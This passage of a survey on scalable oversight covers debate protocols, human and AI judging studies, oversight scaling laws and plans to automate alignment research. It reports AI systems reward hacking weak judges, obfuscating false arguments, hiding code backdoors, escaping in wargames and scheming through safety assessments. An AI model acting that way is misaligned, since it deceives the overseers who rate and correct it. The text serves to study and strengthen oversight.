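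She doesn't have to take part every time, because the developers also train a model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. In the experiments, this took tens of thousands of examples, whereas learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions. The final model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. As Christiano and colleagues say, they give no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

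The timeout bug shows why that might be hard. One function returns a list of the failures it recorded, and another gives full marks for an empty list. Both behave as described, so a helper that examines either one alone can truthfully report that it works. To catch the bug, someone has to think to ask whether an empty list means the same thing in both functions.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, which uses helpers for rating instead of answering. The company first trains simple helpers on work that the researcher can judge unaided, such as listing the functions that affect scoring or writing a test for a given line. She then uses these helpers to rate the agent that writes training code. A reward model learns from her assisted ratings, and the agent trained on it can later help her rate something harder. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of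 the field, notes that each level relies on feedback from the level below. A mistake in the simplest helper could therefore affect all the ratings above it.

Splitting a task into sensible parts doesn't guarantee better oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), raters given AI-prepared subtasks corrected fewer of the AI's errors than raters who worked unaided.

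### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting an opponent choose which part of a question to examine. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Developers train both systems to win this zero-sum game.

In the example, Alice, the AI that wrote the overnight change, claims that it doesn't alter what earns marks. Bob replies that a program that never finishes now gets full marks. Alice says that a separate function catches timeouts and records them as failures. Bob answers that this function works only with an older version of a software library. The researcher settles the matter by looking up which version the company has installed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a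 code review that ends the same way, with a human checking one narrow fact.

A full justification of the change would branch into thousands of points. The debate follows just one path through them, and Bob picks the branch where he expects Alice's argument to fail. If he is good at finding weak points and still loses, that is evidence that the branches nobody examined are sound too.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to measure how much this could expand the range of questions a person can judge. They replaced the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

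| What the judge sees | Condition for a "yes" | Class of questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) | P |
| The question and one AI's evidence x | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| The question, x and an opponent's reply y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length may grow polynomially | The first debater can force a "yes" against any replies | PSPACE |

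PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe it is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved this.

Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

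The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation that a network of s logic gates could perform. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, that gate's output and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a network of about a million gates.

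These results assume that both debaters can work out anything, that training produces perfect play, and that the judge always answers the small question at the end correctly. Irving and colleagues call the results only analogies. They think debate will work in practice if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" with real judges, which they treat as a question for experiment.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which an image classifier tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Neither debater could lie about what a pixel looked like, which makes this an easier setting than an argument in words.

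### Arguments that neither side can untangle

The assumption that debaters can work out anything turned out to matter a lot. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this happened in earlier experiments without anyone trying to produce it.

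For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which. No known method can do that in a reasonable time, so he has to guess which claim to challenge, and he will probably lose the debate even though he is right.

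*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power, but debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. For the overnight change, Alice would have to document how every piece of the code works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

Prover-estimator debate, the reply that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the short path but no longer makes Bob find the false part:

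1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable the possible combinations of true and false subclaims are.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until the last one is simple enough for a human to judge.

If Alice correctly names the direction of Bob's error, she earns an amount that grows with the size of the error. If she names the wrong direction, she loses that amount. The error is the gap between Bob's probability and the human's answer in the final round, and between his probability and his later estimates in earlier rounds.

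If one of Alice's four subclaims is false and neither side knows which, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, for which his estimate is 25 points too low. If she hides the fault among four parts again, he will be off by about 6 points in the next round. Hiding the fault therefore gains her very little, because she can't find a large error in his estimates to exploit.

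The drawback is that an honest prover can lose with a correct argument, because Bob can cast slight doubt on each of many steps that all have to hold. The method therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100.

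The main theorem shows that, with d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to her share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error that he can shrink by using more computing power. She therefore does best by being right almost every time. If she can find only unstable arguments, she will tend to lose even when she is right. The method therefore rejects some good work, but obfuscation doesn't get bad work approved.

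The guarantee has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computing grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. Programs also tend to be unstable in this sense, since one wrong line can break everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice can make her case sturdier by using many overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any single one. The definition of stability in an early version of the paper caused an error in its main theorem, which a version dated July 2026 corrects.

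Some of the same researchers have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob wins outright if he shows that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the ones she cites as support. Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those.

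With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 items. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. After 200 debates, in which a human judges only 200 items, the chance is about 96%. Honesty is also each side's best policy on every question, whatever the other side does, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it assumes nothing about how people reach their answers. Further progress in theory would need assumptions about how people judge.

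### How people judge debates

In early experiments, judges answered questions about a long passage of text, and short debates didn't improve their accuracy in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the passage. Elasky and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks when the judge can also read it, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful evidence. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found weaker and more mixed results for AI judges on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. The researcher's problem resembles these tasks, since she has all the code but lacks the ability or time to follow it.

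*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on subjects few of them knew well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

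| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but judges who saw a debate may still have done no better than guessing. The percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 judges, which is close enough to half that luck could explain it. Voting did better, as Irving and colleagues had hoped when they suggested using several judges, but letting people discuss the debate together didn't help.

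Judges' confidence partly predicted whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, including those in the discussion groups, 61% were right overall. Just over a quarter rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of these confident judges were right.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. A company that tests debate on AI judges because they are cheaper could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how well it works for people.

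Rhetorical tricks can also sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). They helped whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

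The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for whatever sways the judge.

### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller, weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could see when the judge was wrong, but they kept those answers out of the training.

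When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions began to fall, because the model was learning to convince the judge. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, giving the critic whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. A company that can't measure accuracy would not know when to stop training, so lasting improvement matters more to it than the extra two points.

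The critic also learned to exploit the judge when nothing restrained it. In early trials, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, including those where the solution was right. Capping critiques at 150 words fixed this, but a short critique may leave out the detail a judge needs to understand a subtle fault. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues also saw accuracy rise, but their critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Debate can apparently reduce reward hacking, but developers have to keep the two sides balanced, which would be harder on tasks where nobody knows the true answers.

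### When the ability gap widens

In most of these experiments, the judge was somewhat weaker than the AI it judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as that gap grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games out of eleven. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and used the results to estimate how skill at overseeing and skill at evading each rise with general ability.

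They also allowed for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of five stages works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 59% of the time. The estimates below use the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
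| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberately hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest only because a judge guessing at random would score 50%. At this gap, the debate barely helped the judge. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

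The backdoor game is closest to the researcher's situation, and in it general ability helped the attackers far more than the reviewers. This was mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though they were no better at hiding it once they had. The games were simple, the experimenters told the models to misbehave, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a real company, but the attackers' advantage still gives developers a reason to keep each new model close in ability to whatever supervises it. Weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's judgements, raises the same concern.

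### Proofs that a machine can check

When a proof is machine-checked, most of the work of judging it does not depend on how much more able the author is than the reader. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step.

Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which two AIs narrow their disagreement to one inference that a person can follow. A proof checker can go through every inference. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days, according to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. To know what they proved, a reader needs only the theorem's statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ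 = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

Other statements take more work to read. In October the company Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. But the theorem lists every family of these groups and 26 exceptions, and a reader has to confirm that the formal definition of each one matches what mathematicians mean by it. A checked proof also doesn't have to explain why a theorem is true, and many mathematicians care about that explanation.

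For software, the weak point is usually the statement being proved. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, also from October, Anthropic describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. One of the new results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A careful reader will notice that this statement doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or code that runs without crashing but gives the wrong answer.

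The overnight change could pass such a check with its bug intact. Suppose the agents prove that every program with full marks has passed all its tests, but the formal definition of "passed" is "recorded no failure". A program that loops forever then counts as having passed, so the theorem is true despite the bug. The researcher would have to read the definition and work out what it implies for a timeout. A critic or a debate could help her, and she would be judging a page of definitions instead of several thousand lines of code.

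### Use at AI companies

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies may still use them privately, and the claim also depends on what counts as a protocol. Li and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, point out that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already used something like debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, with no human judge. Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment, and its judge was also a model. Many software teams now use AI code review, which is a simple form of critique, but it counts as AI-assisted oversight only where a person checks the AI's findings.

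## When a person with AI judges better than either alone

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together judge better than either does alone, as happened in the 2022 experiment with exam questions. Much of the evidence that AI helps people shows only that they do better with it than without it. If a reviewer finds 60% of bugs alone and 80% with an AI assistant, the assistant has helped her. But if the assistant finds 90% by itself, her company would catch more bugs by using the assistant alone.

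Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that good design should let a person and an AI judge better together than either would alone. It also warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues work out how much a combination could gain. Suppose a person and an AI answer the same questions separately. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. The risk, R, is the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong. An ideal chooser, who picks a right answer whenever either of them has one, would score

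O = P(AI right) + Ω = P(person right) + R.

The ideal chooser therefore beats the AI by Ω, the person by R, and the better of the two by the smaller of Ω and R.

The researchers measured these quantities on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions resemble oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online platform. Three people answered each question unaided, three answered it with one kind of AI help and three with another, which makes 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among the three counted as the human answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI and unaided people, the results were:

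| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone scored 65.3% and people alone scored 62.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%, a possible gain of 12.7 points over Sonnet alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet missed, and the possible gain would have been 21.7 points. It was smaller because questions that are hard for Sonnet tend to be hard for people too.

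Even so, people complemented Sonnet better than Gemini 3 Flash did. On the 3,163 held-out test questions, choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9%. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and people's answers would have scored 79.1%, although the people were no more accurate than Gemini.

The opportunity in ordinary work is probably smaller than 12.7%. The researchers wanted tasks on which both the person and the AI make mistakes, so they kept only datasets where a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected one test of finding backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%.

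### Help that costs corrections

One method showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each method with the model that supplied the help. The last two rows, and Gemini's own accuracy of 63.4%, are derived from the published figures.

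| | Three answers from Sonnet: unaided → aided | Subtasks from Gemini: unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Ideal chooser | 78.0% → 72.4% | 76.6% → 71.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but with AI help people failed to correct about two fifths of the model errors they would have corrected alone, about 220 questions with Sonnet and 210 with Gemini. Gains on the questions the model got right offset this loss, with accuracy there rising by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

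The subtask method achieved complementarity by the plain definition, since aided people scored slightly higher than either Gemini or unaided people. A company that only wanted as many correct answers as possible might adopt it. But for oversight, the useful judgements are the ones that correct the AI's mistakes, and these became rarer. If developers train a model on the aided ratings, they will also reward more of the errors that the model and its judges share.

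One question shows how the help misled people. A trading agent had bought shares after insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. According to the dataset, the report was not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions leaned towards "deceptive", though they also included the right answer with a reason. All three aided raters chose "deceptive", but they were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have accepted the suggestion despite doubting it.

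On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list picked the right one, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice. The subtask method often left people with nothing to answer because Gemini had filled in the subtasks in advance. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of them.

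These comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed. The researchers also tested each method with only one model, so they can't separate the method's effect from the model's. The raters were members of the public, and experts might defer less. Small technical choices also affected the results. On one dataset, the software at first discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, which accounted for most of the subtask method's apparent advantage there. Still, the fall in corrections is large, and it appeared with both methods.

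### Who is better to begin with

Earlier studies found a similar pattern with older AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to allow comparison between different kinds of task.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
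|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks from the same experimenters, who used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept everything it suggested. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This skill mattered in most of the systems they reviewed, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of them.

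In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and ended up with 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and excluding the most unusual ones shrank the loss to −0.20. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

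Results vary widely around these averages, and few of the experiments resemble supervising a frontier model. Still, the experiments weaken the assumption that adding a person to a capable AI makes its judgements more accurate.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement, or a check, would have shown it wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The researcher makes an error of commission if she rejects a good change because her assistant wrongly reported a bug, and an error of omission if she doesn't look for the timeout fault because the assistant failed to mention it. Omissions are harder to study because nothing on the screen prompts the person to disagree.

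People leave some AI mistakes uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

Bad AI advice can mislead even experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they saw a visual explanation of the advice. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This suggests that a researcher would benefit more from a critic that names a bug they can test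 than from a page of reasons why the change is safe.

### Evidence without a verdict

The best-supported remedy is to show people the evidence the AI found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on fact-checking at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether a sentence was accurate. In ten experiments with separate groups of raters, they showed each group different parts of this output or none of it. They used sentences on which the AI had low confidence. On the 280 least certain ones, the AI alone was right about 60% of the time.

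Unaided raters scored 69.3% on those sentences. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations scored 73.3%, the only statistically significant gain from any form of help. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 86% where the AI was right but did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A version of debate, with the AI arguing both sides, avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because people ignored such a long text.

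The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when the raters had practised and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Help designed for novices can evidently hinder people who have become good at the task, so companies would have to keep testing whether their reviewers still benefit.

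Hiding the AI's verdict is also harder for some tasks than others. A quotation from a website exists whether or not the AI understood it. In a code review, however, the AI must choose which of several thousand lines to show, and omitting the faulty line would mislead the researcher as badly as a wrong verdict.

### A judgement recorded before the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this kind of "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance. It also makes over-reliance measurable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right:

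| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

If a company doesn't record a reviewer's answer before she sees the AI's, it can tell that she agreed with the AI, but not whether she would have given the same answer on her own.

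Studies that record a person's first answer often find large gains from AI help. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after people read an AI's analysis. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) gained more. People alone answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly, and an AI chosen at random answered slightly more than half. Together they reached 81.7%, above the roughly three quarters that the best AI on each team would have scored. The teams beat both people and AI alone even though the AI was stronger than the people, so the pattern in the 106 experiments has exceptions. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the AI responses they saw, and most of the gain came from people recognising a right answer once they had seen it.

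Neither result shows that recording the first answer caused the improvement, since both come from comparing the same people before and after advice. A trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, comes closer to testing whether the order matters. Clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but working with it was not clearly better than using the AI alone. Committing to an answer first may also make people less willing to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study of 27 people, found that the odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, after adjusting for who was right.

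The remedy also preserves the reviewer's independent judgement, even if the reviewer later defers to the AI, as long as the company stores the first answer. In the October 2026 study, storing it would keep the opportunity at 12.7% instead of 7.1%, provided the company could tell when to use the stored answer.

### Asking people only where they can add something

The usual way to combine human and AI judgment is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the remaining questions to people. In the fact-checking work, the AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and people were right on 80.6% when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending people only those sentences raised the system's overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues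 chose the confidence threshold on the same data they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain slightly. Practice may also explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again.

Later attempts on more varied tasks gained much less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The AI scored 68.9% and people 49.9%, with an opportunity of 8.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from luck. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than a coin toss.

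Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the AI or the people alone, whichever was more accurate. The best pairing, Sonnet with unaided people, gained about one point on the held-out questions, while an ideal router would have gained twelve. On the safety and deception datasets, three of the routers all missed the same 59% or so of available human corrections, compared with 3% to 4% elsewhere. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time on many of these questions, so there was no sign that they should go to a person.

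A router has to be selective about which of Sonnet's questions it hands to people. Unaided people were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet missed and on about 76% of those it got right. If those rates hold for the questions the router selects, handing them over improves accuracy only if Sonnet is wrong on more than 39% of them. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all questions, so even if the router selected questions with an above-average error rate of 38%, handing them to these raters would make the results slightly worse.

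Two AIs with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, a hospital would have to send 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to a clinician but only 29.6% of Sonnet's, because Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes rules for deciding which AI answers to release so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. Experts first have to grade enough of the AI's work to set the rules, so this approach needs people who can recognise the right answer.

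### As the AI gets more accurate

The opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate. If people still corrected 36.7% of the AI's mistakes, the opportunity would be 3.7% with an AI that was right 90% of the time and less than 0.4% with one that was right 99% of the time. The share of mistakes that people can correct will probably fall too, because the easy ones tend to disappear first. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were 19 percentage points less accurate than the AI and corrected about 29% of its errors.

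Letting people decide also does more harm as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its reviewers do as well as the unaided raters did with Sonnet. If the reviewers' answers always replaced the AI's, they would correct about 37 errors and introduce more than 2,300 new ones.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but in safety work some do more harm than others. If the researcher with the overnight change raises a false alarm, the company loses an afternoon, while a fault she misses affects every model it trains with that code. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from the harder aim of outperforming both the person and the AI, and a company can pursue the first without achieving the second.

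One way to combine a person's judgement with an AI's, without a router, is to let either veto a task. Among the household robot's tasks that spelled out their objects and actions, vetoes by unaided people would have stopped 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have carried out, along with 15 safe ones that Sonnet correctly accepted. With Gemini the figures were 20 and 14, a smaller benefit but still worthwhile if an unsafe action does serious damage. The veto depends on independent judgement, though. On the dataset's detailed unsafe plans, human accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

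Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved after AI becomes the better judge on average. AI may keep failing unexpectedly at particular problems. On questions about what people want, human answers are right by definition. And a capable model might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives. The experiments reveal less about sabotage because they mostly measured unintentional mistakes. A model trying to get something past its reviewers would choose errors that people tend to miss, so combining human and AI judgment would help least where reviewers needed it most.

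Improving the human judges would also create more cases where a person with AI judges better than either alone. The fact-checkers improved by 7.6 points, either through practice or because the less able ones dropped out, which suggests that selecting and training reviewers deserves as much attention as designing their tools. But checking whether any of this works requires knowing the right answers, and Jain and colleagues expect those to become harder to collect as AI approaches the level of the experts who supply them. When an expert and an AI disagree and nobody can establish which is right, it is unclear whether combining their judgments would improve the result or make it worse.

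## Handing safety research to AI

Critics, debates and routing rules all came from alignment research. Researchers in this field look for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and test whether the systems do. The field has more ideas than people to try them. Having AI agents do much of the work is central to Carlsmith's plan for keeping AI development within a safe range.

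Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, outline how a company might do this before arguing that it could go badly wrong:

1. The company builds agents that can write code, run experiments and search other models for flaws. It confirms that they are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. People and agents work together on aligning the next, slightly more capable generation. They finish with a safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new model is to be scheming and gives the evidence.
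3. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys the new model, which joins the research on its own successor.
4. Agents take on more of the work in each generation. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility for the research.

Late in this process, people would act much like a funding body that reads the results of a grant. The researcher who today has to approve a change to the training code would instead have to approve the agents' conclusion that the next model is safe. The company keeps each step small so that the current agents are able to align the next model. An early mistake can still carry forward, because a scheming model that passes its assessment then helps to assess its successor.

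People can get most of the benefit of automating safety research without handing it over completely. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by Carlsmith, sets an earlier goal of AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), adapting a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. People could still watch the AI's work and step in when they find a problem. Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more able than people. People might therefore manage to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence without AI help.

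### Extending a researcher's own thinking

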